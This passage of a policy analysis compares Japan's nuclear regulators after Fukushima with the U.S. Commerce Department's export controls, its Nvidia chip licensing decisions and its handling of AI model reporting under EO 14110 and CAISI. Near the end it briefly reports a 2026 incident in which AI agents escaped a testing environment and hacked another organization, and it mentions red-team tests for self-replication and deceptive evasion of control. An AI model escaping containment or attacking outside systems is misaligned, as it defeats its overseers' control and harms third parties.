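Japan's parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), which reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made. It found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant's grounds could cause a total loss of power. They also knew that a wave higher than the official estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the cores. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about these risks, but gave the company no specific instructions.

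NISA did not tell the public about these discussions and kept no records of them, so nobody outside could ask what had happened to the warning. It also accepted a civil engineering society's method for estimating tsunami heights without checking whether it was valid, even though power companies had improperly influenced its development.

TEPCO also withheld information. In 2008 its staff calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at the plant. The company did not give NISA that figure until March 7, 2011, four days before the accident. But NISA had seen an estimate of nearly 9 meters in 2009 and had not ordered better defenses.

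The Nuclear Safety Commission handled the blackout warnings less well. Its 1990 design guide told companies they need not plan for a long loss of all alternating-current power, because they could expect to repair the lines or generators quickly. When the commission reconsidered this in the early 1990s, it asked the power companies to write the justification for leaving the guide unchanged. NAIIC's English summary attributes the request to NISA, which did not yet exist.

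NISA missed a later chance to prepare the plants for a blackout. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American regulators ordered nuclear plants to prepare for the loss of large areas to fire or explosions, partly with portable equipment. They briefed NISA on these measures, but NISA did not tell Japan's power companies. NAIIC thought the accident might have been prevented if NISA had told TEPCO and TEPCO had acted.

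### Capture, culture or the ministry

NAIIC concluded that the power companies had captured their regulators, largely because the companies knew so much more. It wanted a new regulator independent of the companies, the promotional ministries and politicians. NAIIC also said the regulators were reluctant to write new rules because they had committed themselves to the idea that Japanese reactors were already safe. The government had used the same assurance to promote reactors to the towns that would host them, and a tougher rule would have suggested that the assurance was wrong.

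The Nuclear Safety Commission was outside METI and had no duty to promote nuclear power, yet it let the companies supply the excuse for a weak guide. This is the main difficulty with blaming METI. A shared faith in the plants explains the commission's behavior better than organizational structure does. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), an American study, likewise identifies the lack of a strong safety culture as an important contributing factor.

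METI's control over NISA probably made that culture harder to challenge, since NISA's officials depended for promotion on a ministry that wanted more reactors. But moving NISA to another ministry in 2001 would probably not have been enough to get higher seawalls built by 2011. The agency would have had the same staff and tsunami estimates, and it would have needed the confidence to overrule TEPCO.

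### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

By June 2011, the governing Democratic Party was calling for NISA's removal from METI, according to The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011). Parliament passed the necessary law a year later, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission in September 2012.

The NRA has a chair and four other commissioners. The prime minister appoints them for five years with parliament's consent and can dismiss them only on grounds listed in the law. The NRA is attached to the environment ministry for administrative purposes, but the commissioners make their own decisions and have the licensing power that once belonged to the METI minister. They must report to parliament every year.

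The law's "no-return rule" bars the NRA's staff from transferring to ministries that promote nuclear power. The government's draft applied it only to senior officials. According to *主張/異動ルールの緩和/原子力規制の独立をくずすな* (2026), an editorial in the Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, the opposition parties, which then included the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), insisted on applying it to all staff.

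The rule does not stop METI officials from moving to the NRA. In 2022 former METI officials filled all three of the top posts on the NRA's staff. They could not expect to go back, which removes the incentive to please a future boss at METI but not the habits of a career spent there. Companies that the NRA regulates also lend it employees. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group, complains in *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) that some of these employees work in licensing. It acknowledges that they are not allowed to handle matters involving their own employer and are a small share of the NRA's 1,064 staff.

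The NRA has been much more willing than NISA to keep reactors shut. It required every plant to pass a review under new standards before restarting, and in November 2024 it refused to approve a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault beneath it.

The NRA's handling of a whistleblower also compares well with the events of 2000. In February 2025 someone reported that Chubu Electric had manipulated earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. The NRA's staff interviewed the informant and questioned the company, which admitted misconduct that December. In January 2026 the NRA scrapped its review of the plant's reactors, according to The Japan News' *Japan's Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026). But Chubu had been choosing favorable data since at least 2012. Kyodo's *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator*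 (2026) quotes a source who thinks the practice may have started under NISA, after a 2009 earthquake. The NRA, an independent regulator, acted on the tip in under a year, but its reviewers had not caught the fraud before then.

### Pressure on the new regulator

Japan's government wants more nuclear power again. In June 2026 METI proposed replacing up to five old reactors by the 2040s and 11 to 14 by the 2050s, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan proposes replacement of up to 14 nuclear reactors* (2026).

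METI has recovered one of the powers it lost. The 2012 reforms had generally limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible 20-year extension. In 2022, before the NRA's commissioners had considered changing this limit, NRA staff discussed it informally with METI's energy officials. A 2023 law gave METI control of operating periods and let companies leave some of the time a reactor had spent shut down out of the count, so reactors can now run more than 60 years after they first started. The NRA still has to approve the safety of aging plants. One commissioner, Akira Ishiwatari, voted against the NRA's part of the plan.

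The NRA has also become more flexible about protection against terrorism. Plants must build a separate facility from which operators can cool a reactor after an attack. The original deadline was five years after the NRA approved their construction plans. In 2019 the NRA refused to extend it, and Kyushu Electric had to shut down its Sendai reactors the next year until it finished the work. By February 2026, 11 of 12 reactors had missed the deadline. The NRA's chair, Shinsuke Yamanaka, then argued in The Japan News' *NRA Looks to Review Deadline for N-Plants to Install Anti-Terrorism Facilities* (2026) that a regulator should not enforce rules that companies can't follow however hard they try, and denied that this was deregulation.

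By August the NRA had decided to count the five years from the start of commercial operation instead. Aliyeva's *Japan extends deadline for nuclear anti-terror facilities* notes that this spares an Onagawa reactor a possible shutdown in December. Yamanaka's argument is reasonable if the original schedule was unrealistic, but Kyushu Electric had shown that companies could comply by keeping their reactors off until they had built the facilities. The NRA has no duty to promote nuclear power, so this decision may simply show that any regulator finds it hard to shut down most of an industry.

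The no-return rule may be loosened next. About half of the NRA's staff are in their 50s or older, according to The Japan News' *Government to Establish 'Command Center' for Developing Nuclear Power Personnel* (2026), and the rule makes the agency less attractive to ambitious officials in other ministries, who could not go back. An IAEA team that visited in early 2026 recommended making it easier for staff to move. The team also praised the agency's clear leadership and transparent decisions, according to the NRA's annual report, but the IAEA viewed NISA favorably in 2007, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on such praise.

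On June 8, 2026, the LDP, now in government, urged Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi to relax the rule it had helped toughen in 2012. Shimbun Akahata reports that the party also said enforcement of safety rules must not stop reactors from running. Yamanaka told parliament on June 17 that changing the rule would raise concerns about the NRA's independence and required careful thought.

In *エネルギー安全保障に関する提言* (2026), the LDP's coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party (Nippon Ishin no Kai), asked METI's minister in July for faster NRA reviews and a fresh look at the staffing restrictions. According to JAIF, an industry association, the party would keep the restrictions on senior officials. This change would be close to the draft the LDP rejected in 2012. It would let junior staff gain experience elsewhere, but the people who do the daily work of reviewing reactors could again hope for a career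 at METI.

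## Export promotion and export control inside the Commerce Department

The U.S. Commerce Department once combined promotion and control even more closely than Japan's METI did. In the early 1980s, one Commerce official was responsible both for helping American companies sell abroad and for deciding which of their sales to forbid. Congress assigned export control to a different official in 1985, but both officials still answer to the secretary of commerce.

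### One administration for both jobs

The 1903 law that founded the Commerce Department gave it the duty to develop American trade and industry. According to the International Trade Administration's *Brief History*, a bureau set up in 1912 had orders to "foster, promote, and develop" manufacturing and to find markets for it at home and abroad. In 1941 the department reorganized that bureau around defense needs and export controls.

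Export controls are rules that stop companies from sending certain goods or know-how to certain countries without permission. Commerce's controls mainly cover dual-use items, which are civilian products such as computers and machine tools that could also help a foreign military. Export controls became a permanent part of peacetime policy in 1949, when the United States was relying on better technology to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces.

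*Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1979* listed export controls among Commerce's trade functions, along with antidumping duties and help for firms hurt by imports. The International Trade Administration (ITA) opened in January 1980 to handle these functions. Its head, the under secretary for international trade, was in charge of both export promotion and export licensing.

### The objections of the early 1980s

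Critics soon blamed this arrangement for letting Western technology reach the Soviet military. In *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Geran and Weinrod (1983) attributed Commerce's "generally poor record" on national security controls to the conflict between promoting exports and restraining them. They thought a department with both jobs would almost inevitably hold back on measures that upset business.

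Their evidence for this was thin. They also blamed the relaxed trade policy of the 1970s, which presidents and Congress had set, and they acknowledged that Commerce's enforcement had improved enormously in the previous two years. In a footnote, they conceded that no licensing system can guarantee a security-minded policy, because the administration in power makes the crucial decisions and can override security concerns.

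Senator Jake Garn and 18 colleagues introduced a bill in February 1983 to move export controls to a new independent agency, the Office of Strategic Trade. The Senate Banking Committee saw merit in the idea but only asked the president for a plan. In its report, preserved in the Reagan Library's *JGR/Export Administration*, the committee proposed a separate under secretary for export controls within Commerce. It wanted this official "shielded from responsibilities for the promotion of exports" because those duties would create at least the appearance of a conflict of interest.

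The committee also wanted to give the Customs Service primary responsibility for enforcement. Its argument for this was mostly practical, since Customs already had trained investigators at the ports and offices abroad, and Commerce would have had to hire hundreds of people to match them.

The Defense Department wanted a larger role in export licensing. It already reviewed applications to export to the Soviet bloc, and in 1981 it claimed the right to review sales to friendlier countries too, in case buyers there passed the goods on. Commerce protested this claim. *The Department of Defense's Role in Free-World Export Licensing*, a 1988 note in the Duke Law Journal, describes the dispute and several years of failed legislation. The Senate voted to give Defense this power explicitly, while the House feared that a Defense veto would cost American exporters sales. In January 1985, Ronald Reagan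 temporarily settled the dispute with a classified directive that let Defense review high-technology exports to 15 noncommunist destinations.

### A separate bureau

In the Export Administration Amendments Act of July 1985, the U.S. Congress divided enforcement instead of transferring it. Customs got the power to search and seize goods at ports and borders, while Commerce kept most enforcement inside the country and decisions on civil penalties. The act also created the new under secretary, who, according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative and regulatory authority*, was to carry out all the functions "of the Secretary" under the export control law. Licensing therefore had its own chief, but the powers still belonged to the Secretary.

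Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige opposed the change. The law called for an under secretary by October 1, 1986, but he got a year's delay from Congress. The Bureau of Export Administration opened on October 1, 1987, and took over licensing from ITA.

Garn had not expected the new post to be enough, and he hoped that a new export control office at the Pentagon would counter the "natural pro-trade bias inherent at the Commerce Department". Morehead, in *Export Controls*, also found the 1985 amendments inadequate. He blamed the failures of export control mainly on dividing the work among Commerce, State and Defense, and wanted a single independent agency. Garn had proposed such an agency himself in 1983, so the Pentagon office was presumably his second choice.

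The best evidence of how Commerce and Defense shared export licensing is a 1986 study by the GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, described in the Duke note. Over a 12-day period, Commerce overrode about two-thirds of Defense's recommendations to deny licenses for noncommunist destinations. Commerce looked for a specific problem with a shipment before refusing it, whereas Defense objected to whole categories of shipments. Each department acted much as its mission would predict. But the two-thirds figure doesn't show which department was right, and Commerce complained that many of Defense's objections were too vague to use.

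A National Academy of Sciences panel sided with exporters in 1987. It thought the Defense Department had too much influence, and noted that 5 percent of applications took 100 days or more. Representative Don Bonker said that in more than two years and 30,000 applications, Defense had only once supplied information that Commerce couldn't have obtained otherwise. Richard Perle, the Defense official in charge, replied that his department protected licensing from commercial and foreign pressure. Bonker's figure doesn't quite settle this, because officials can resist pressure without having new information.

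The bureau later acquired promotional work of its own. In April 2002 Commerce renamed it the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). FreightWaves' *U.S. Commerce Department Renames BXA* quotes its head, Kenneth Juster, including "defense trade advocacy" among its jobs, which meant helping American arms makers win foreign contracts. BIS's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2021* (2020) describes the bureau's mission as running an effective export control system and "promoting continued U.S. strategic technological leadership". The second half of that mission could justify either withholding a chip from a rival or selling the chip so that the American company can afford to design a better one.

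### How an application moves through four departments

A company that wants to export a controlled item applies to BIS. Under an executive order that Bill Clinton signed in 1995, BIS has nine days to act on the application or refer it to the departments of State, Defense and Energy. These departments may review any application but can decline to see routine ones. A department then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If it misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

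If the departments disagree, the application goes to a series of committees.

| Level | Who takes part | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | Working-level officials of the four departments | The chair, from Commerce, decides after hearing the others |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, with Commerce in the chair | Majority vote |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, with Commerce in the chair | Majority vote |
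| President | The president | Alone |

A department that loses at one level has five days to appeal to the next. The whole process is supposed to take no more than 90 days.

Commerce can overrule the other departments only at the lowest level, and they can appeal. Above that, it has one vote out of four. A Commerce official who wants to approve a doubtful sale must therefore persuade people who get no credit for exports, or at least expect to win an appeal. Referral is useful even when nobody objects, because officials in other departments then know that the application exists, and BIS can't simply set aside an awkward one.

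The process has weaknesses too. A department that lacks the engineers to study an application within 30 days loses its say. Appealing every disagreement would use up senior officials' time, and the president can overrule all the departments. The other departments also have their own interests. State may want to please an ally, and Defense may want American suppliers to stay profitable.

### The drive to export American AI

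Commerce's promotional work on AI expanded greatly in 2025. In July the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a list of policies meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* finds that nearly two-fifths of the plan's recommendations involve Commerce. These include promoting exports of AI technology and enforcing export controls on it.

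On the day the plan came out, Donald Trump ordered Commerce to create the American AI Exports Program. The program invites groups of companies to propose complete AI packages for foreign customers, with chips, data centers, models, security measures and applications. Commerce consults other agencies and chooses which packages get priority, and the government can then support them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. ITA, which lost export licensing in 1987, runs the program.

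The order requires the packages to comply with export controls. If a package includes advanced chips that need a license for the destination country, ITA will be trying to complete a sale that BIS may have to block. The two offices have different heads, as the Senate committee wanted in 1983, but the secretary would have to explain to the president why a priority export had stalled.

Some advocates of a stronger Commerce Department see no great difficulty in combining promotion with control. *Modernizing the Department of Commerce for Strategic Competition*, a January 2025 memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on technology and national security, urged the department to lead on AI, promote technology exports and tighten its export controls. This combination makes sense if the aim is to sell to friendly countries and refuse rivals, but it is harder to manage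 when an American company's most valuable untapped market is a rival country.

### Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, wanted to sell them to China. BIS had restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later, so the company designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would also need a license, citing the risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The decision is evidence that Commerce is willing to hurt a national champion, even under a secretary openly committed to American dominance in AI.

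The policy lasted three months. In July, shortly after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the company announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. He wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology, and he linked the change to a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China.

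Trump confirmed in August that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the chips they were now allowed to sell in China. He said he had first asked for 20 percent. Critics objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the 2018 export control law forbids charging fees for license applications.

Twenty former officials and policy experts, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, also objected on security grounds. They wrote to Lutnick in July that the H20 would speed up China's most advanced AI work. The H20 is slow at training models, but it has a lot of fast memory, which makes it good at running them.

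Few H20s reached China under the new policy. The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying them, and Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter when the license requirement took effect, before sales stopped.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the United States would receive a 25 percent share. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. Trump said the sales would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, and that Commerce was "finalizing the details". The same day, federal prosecutors announced charges in a scheme to smuggle H200s and similar chips to China.

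BIS published the details in January 2026. It replaced its presumption that it would deny licenses for chips like the H200 with a case-by-case review. An exporter must show, among other things, that:

- its sales will not leave American customers short of chips
- its shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of what it sells in the United States
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips
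- the buyer has procedures to keep out unauthorized users

Trump also imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to other countries. Contractors in Taiwan make the H200, but the testing rule requires it to pass through the United States, so the government could collect its share as an import tax. This arrangement was presumably meant to avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

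Supporters of the sales, including Huang, argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, which would use the profits to make better chips. Opponents replied that China's AI companies were short of computing power, and that Huawei would keep improving with or without American competition. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved, with support from both parties, a bill that would let Congress block such sales. In late February Nvidia told investors that the government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers. The company had not yet earned anything from these chips and did not know whether China would let them in.

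### The bureau or the White House

The White House evidently made the H200 decision, since Trump announced it before BIS had written the rule, and the bureau then worked out the conditions. It is less clear who decided on the H20 reversal. Lutnick defended it in public and BIS issued the licenses, but it followed a meeting with the president, and Trump negotiated the payment himself.

This matters for assigning blame, because Trump could still have directed the head of BIS to allow the sales if BIS had been in the Defense Department or a separate agency in 2025. Geran and Weinrod made this point in their 1983 footnote. It also counts against another of their proposals, a White House office to coordinate export controls, which would have moved the work closer to the person who made these decisions.

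Review by other departments offered little protection, because it relies on their officials being able to appeal to the president when Commerce wants to approve a sale. An appeal is pointless if the president has already announced a decision. Licensing deliberations are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Defense, State or Energy objected.

Commerce's promotional mission may still have contributed. Lutnick was responsible for controlling exports, but his argument about making Chinese developers dependent on American technology was an argument for exporting more. A secretary with no exports to promote might have argued with the president in private, or at least been slower to agree. But a defense secretary could also have supported the exports for security reasons, believing that China would be easier to restrain if it depended on American chips.

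The revenue share adds a new conflict at Commerce. Like the old Minerals Management Service, the government now stands to earn money from the activity it regulates. The money doesn't go to BIS, so individual licensing officers have little reason to care about it, but the politicians who set policy for them may care a great deal.

### A small bureau with a large job

BIS has also been short of money. Its budget was about $191 million in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. For 2026, the administration asked for $303 million and Congress provided $235 million. The bureau has fewer than 600 employees and handles close to 40,000 license applications a year. Only about a dozen of its officers are stationed abroad to check where exports end up.

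The Special Competitive Studies Project says outdated computer systems and insufficient resources limit what BIS can do. It suggests using software to search shipping records for suspicious transfers, and rewarding whistleblowers as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Federation of American Scientists says Commerce can't easily compete for technical staff because AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the usual federal pay cap. It proposes a government-funded laboratory that could pay more and help Commerce judge which chips and models need controls.

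A staff shortage can explain much of what BIS misses. A dozen officers can't visit every data center that might be reselling chips to China, and a hundred would make smuggling harder. But more staff would not have changed the president's mind about the H20 and H200 licenses, because the government already knew who was selling the chips, where they were going and roughly what they could do.

But the two problems can reinforce each other. A bureau without enough engineers has to rely on companies to explain their own products, which makes a commercial argument harder to refute. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants Commerce to do more for American technology companies, also notes concerns that industry has sometimes had undue influence on export control decisions. More money would help BIS check what companies tell it, if its superiors want to know what it finds.

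## Commerce's record as the recipient of AI reports, 2023 to 2026

Under a 2023 presidential order, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began collecting reports on AI models while it was already struggling to check what companies told it about chips. It made developers report once, in early 2024. A year later a new president revoked the order, and Commerce has since learned about advanced models mainly from developers who agree to show them.

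### What the 2023 order demanded

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", and from anyone with a very large computing cluster.

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly useful AI model that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if the company added safeguards for its users.

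This definition is hard to apply to a model that nobody has trained yet. The order also set interim thresholds based on computing power, which companies can estimate in advance. Companies had to report a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. They had to report a computing cluster if it could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second and its machines were in one data center, connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

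A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would need about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A cluster one-tenth as fast would need nearly four months. Its owner would not have to report the cluster, but would still have to report a model trained on it with that many operations.

Developers had to keep the government informed about three things:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
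- who owned and held the finished models' parameters, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior, and what the company had done in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of Commerce, was to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, developers had to hand over any red-team results on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on using tools to influence real or virtual events, and on whether a model could copy or spread itself. The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for cyberattacks.

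Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets a president influence American industry for national defense, for instance by making companies prioritize federal contracts, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. It also lets the government demand information from companies, including for studies of what industry can supply.

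A speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing asked what AI developers' test results had to do with defense production. The speaker also objected that the Defense Production Act grants extraordinary powers for wars and emergencies, whereas AI is not going away. That is a fair objection to running a permanent system under an emergency law, but a weaker one to asking companies questions, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had long used the same act to survey defense suppliers.

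### The survey of January 2024

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told an audience at Stanford that companies would have to inform the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. She did not say how the government might use the information, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. The following Monday, the White House announced that companies now had to share the information, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024).

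The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* points out that BIS's survey regulations contained no automatic reporting, so nobody had to respond until BIS issued a survey. Both announcements gave the impression of a standing duty, but a company that answered in February 2024 and began a huge training run in June probably did not have to tell Commerce about it until BIS asked again.

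The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later called the exercise a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), its announcement of a proposed permanent rule. BIS did not disclose in the announcement or the proposed rule how many companies had answered or what they had reported, so outsiders can't judge how well Commerce handled the answers. The survey was apparently the only time Commerce used the order to compel AI developers to report, and its only visible result was the proposal to collect reports regularly.

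### The rule BIS proposed

BIS published the proposal in September 2024. Because its authority came from the Defense Production Act, BIS had to explain how the reports would help American industry support national defense. In its Federal Register notice (2024), BIS argued that defense companies would need powerful AI models to remain internationally competitive, so the government had to know who could build such models and whether it should act "to stimulate development" of them. BIS also wanted to know whether the models were reliable enough for military use, whether attackers could disable or manipulate them, and whether foreign adversaries or terrorists could use them to develop weapons.

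The reporting duty therefore had a promotional purpose from the start, even though Biden had created it in a section headed "Ensuring Safe and Reliable AI". That purpose would hardly have affected the questions, which were to cover the same subjects as the order. It could have mattered once BIS received an alarming answer, because the report might justify either helping or restraining the company. BIS did not specify who would receive a warning or how quickly.

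The proposed procedure began with a short notice from the company, followed by detailed questions from BIS.

| What the company does | When |
|---|---|
| Emails BIS about its large training runs and clusters, including those planned for the next six months | By April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 |
| Answers BIS's detailed questions | Within 30 days |
| Corrects an incomplete notice or answer | Within 14 days |
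| Clarifies its answers if BIS asks | Within 7 days, unless BIS grants an extension |
| Confirms that it has nothing new to report | Every quarter, until it has done so seven times in a row |

A company that decided on April 16 to start a large training run in May would not have to notify BIS until July 15. Even if BIS sent its questions that day, the answers would not be due until mid-August. By then the company might have finished the model, and the rule gave BIS no power to delay the model's release.

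BIS kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models but raised the minimum link speed for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. It left biological models to a separate survey, although the order had set their threshold at a thousandth of the computing power. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and acknowledged that the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". The rule was aimed instead at models that companies were about to build.

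The reports would have been secret. The Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish such information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defense. There are good reasons for this, such as keeping thieves from learning how a company guards its models. But if BIS had received a frightening test result and done nothing, the public could have learned of it from the reports only with the president's approval. Congress had made the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor advice public in 1957 to prevent that kind of silence.

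### What the commenters wanted

BIS took comments until October 11, 2024. Industry groups mostly accepted mandatory reporting and argued about how often companies should report. CCIA (2024), an association of computer, internet and telecommunications companies, asked for one or two reports a year and 60 days to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby unconnected to the department, wanted annual reports. The software association SIIA (2024) also raised concerns about quarterly reporting but thought BIS's experience with export controls helped explain why Commerce had given the bureau the job.

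The main complaint was the amount of work. BIS had estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies. CCIA and the Chamber both considered this far too low, since a company would need to involve its engineers, safety testers, sales forecasters and lawyers. They may well be right, but 333 hours is about eight weeks of work for one person, and even ten times as much would occupy fewer than two full-time employees. A company that can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations can afford to pay them. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported quarterly reports, likewise described the costs in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) as minimal compared with those of building large models.

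The industry groups were more persuasive when they argued that the proposal was unclear. A company could not easily tell from it whether it had to describe the same cluster again every quarter. CCIA suggested letting companies simply confirm that a cluster they had already reported was still running. It also wanted BIS to list activities that did not count as training and to adopt a consistent way of counting operations.

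Supporters and critics agreed that BIS needed a safer way to receive the reports. BIS had called the information "extremely sensitive" but proposed that companies email their notices. CCIA asked for stronger safeguards, and the Center for AI Policy recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform. CCIA and the Chamber also wanted an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government records.

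Omaar (2024) wrote *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. She asked the bureau to adjust reporting on open-source models, which developers release for others to use and modify, so that the rule would not disadvantage them.

Some supporters thought BIS was relying too heavily on companies to report on themselves. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, recommended a registry of AI chips to track large concentrations of computing hardware, and a confidential channel for the companies' employees. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposed a voluntary channel open to both employees and third parties. A registry could help BIS find a cluster that its owner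 had not disclosed, and an employee could reveal a bad test result that a company had left out. BIS would have had to protect its informants better than Japan's trade ministry apparently protected Kei Sugaoka, who reported falsified inspections at Fukushima.

### How the duty ended

The Center for AI Policy had also urged Congress to authorize the reporting requirements explicitly. Congress did not, so the requirements depended on an executive order, which Donald Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. As of November 2024, BIS had not finalized its rule, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.

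Trump's revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not repeal the Defense Production Act. BIS's notice cited a 2012 order as the source of the bureau's authority under the act. Commerce could therefore probably have sent AI companies another mandatory survey, much as it had a year earlier. Under Trump, it turned to voluntary testing instead.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

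Soon after Biden's order, Commerce launched a center for safe AI at NIST, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce* page. Howard Lutnick turned this center, the AI Safety Institute, into CAISI in June 2025.

Biden had told NIST to write guidelines for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and to develop ways to measure abilities that could cause harm, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. Lutnick kept much of this, telling CAISI to study "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to help industry write voluntary standards. He also asked it to compare American AI with rivals' AI, assess the state of international competition, and look for hidden malicious behavior in adversaries' systems.

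The larger change concerned foreign governments. Biden had promised in his order to work with allies on a framework for managing AI's risks. The U.S. Department of Commerce instead told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technologies by foreign governments. This creates a conflict, because if CAISI finds that an American model is dangerous, the finding gives foreign regulators an argument for the kind of rules CAISI is supposed to resist.

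Biden's list of dangers included models that evade human control, but Lutnick's did not. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a system of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped its testing environment and hacked into another organization. Anthropic and Meta soon described similar incidents, according to Gold's CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’*. CAISI may still study such behavior, since Lutnick gave his list only as examples, but a small office will probably start with the dangers its secretary has named.

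CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of models under voluntary agreements with developers. Under earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, NIST was to receive access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for publishing the results and left out other leading developers. If a company declines to sign, CAISI can't force it to submit a model. When a developer does cooperate, CAISI can test the model directly, whereas BIS's rule would have provided only the company's account.

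CAISI has about 30 employees, roughly a third as many as Britain's AI Security Institute, and Gold reports that it lacked a permanent director. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that only the government can adequately check some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might reveal it. He considered CAISI essential for such tests but underused by the government. CAISI would need help from the intelligence agencies to test for classified information, because the evaluations it leads are unclassified.

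### A review of state AI laws

In December 2025 Trump gave Commerce a task nearly opposite to its 2023 assignment. In the order "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", he told the department to identify state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy and to report to the White House by March 11, 2026. According to *Department Of Commerce Report On State Artificial Intelligence Laws* (Shapiro, 2026), the review included laws against discrimination by automated systems, rules on political deepfakes, and reporting duties for AI developers. Colorado, California and New York had attracted particular attention.

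Trump had created a task force at the Justice Department to consider suing over the laws that Commerce identified. State laws remained in force, and Shapiro's article, which appeared two days after the deadline, still described Commerce's report as forthcoming.

There is a reasonable case for the review, because a developer that must answer similar questions from several states in different formats does extra work without making anyone much safer. A single federal duty would be simpler. Later in March the administration issued a framework recommending that Congress adopt a unified national approach, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). But in early 2026 there was no federal reporting duty to replace the state ones. Commerce, which had earlier been told to collect reports from AI companies, was now looking for state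 laws that the federal government might challenge because they required such reports.

The order also asked Commerce to point out state approaches that fit federal policy, so its task went beyond listing laws to target. But Commerce was still to judge each law by whether it helped or hindered the administration's goals, which included American competitiveness.

### The announcement that disappeared

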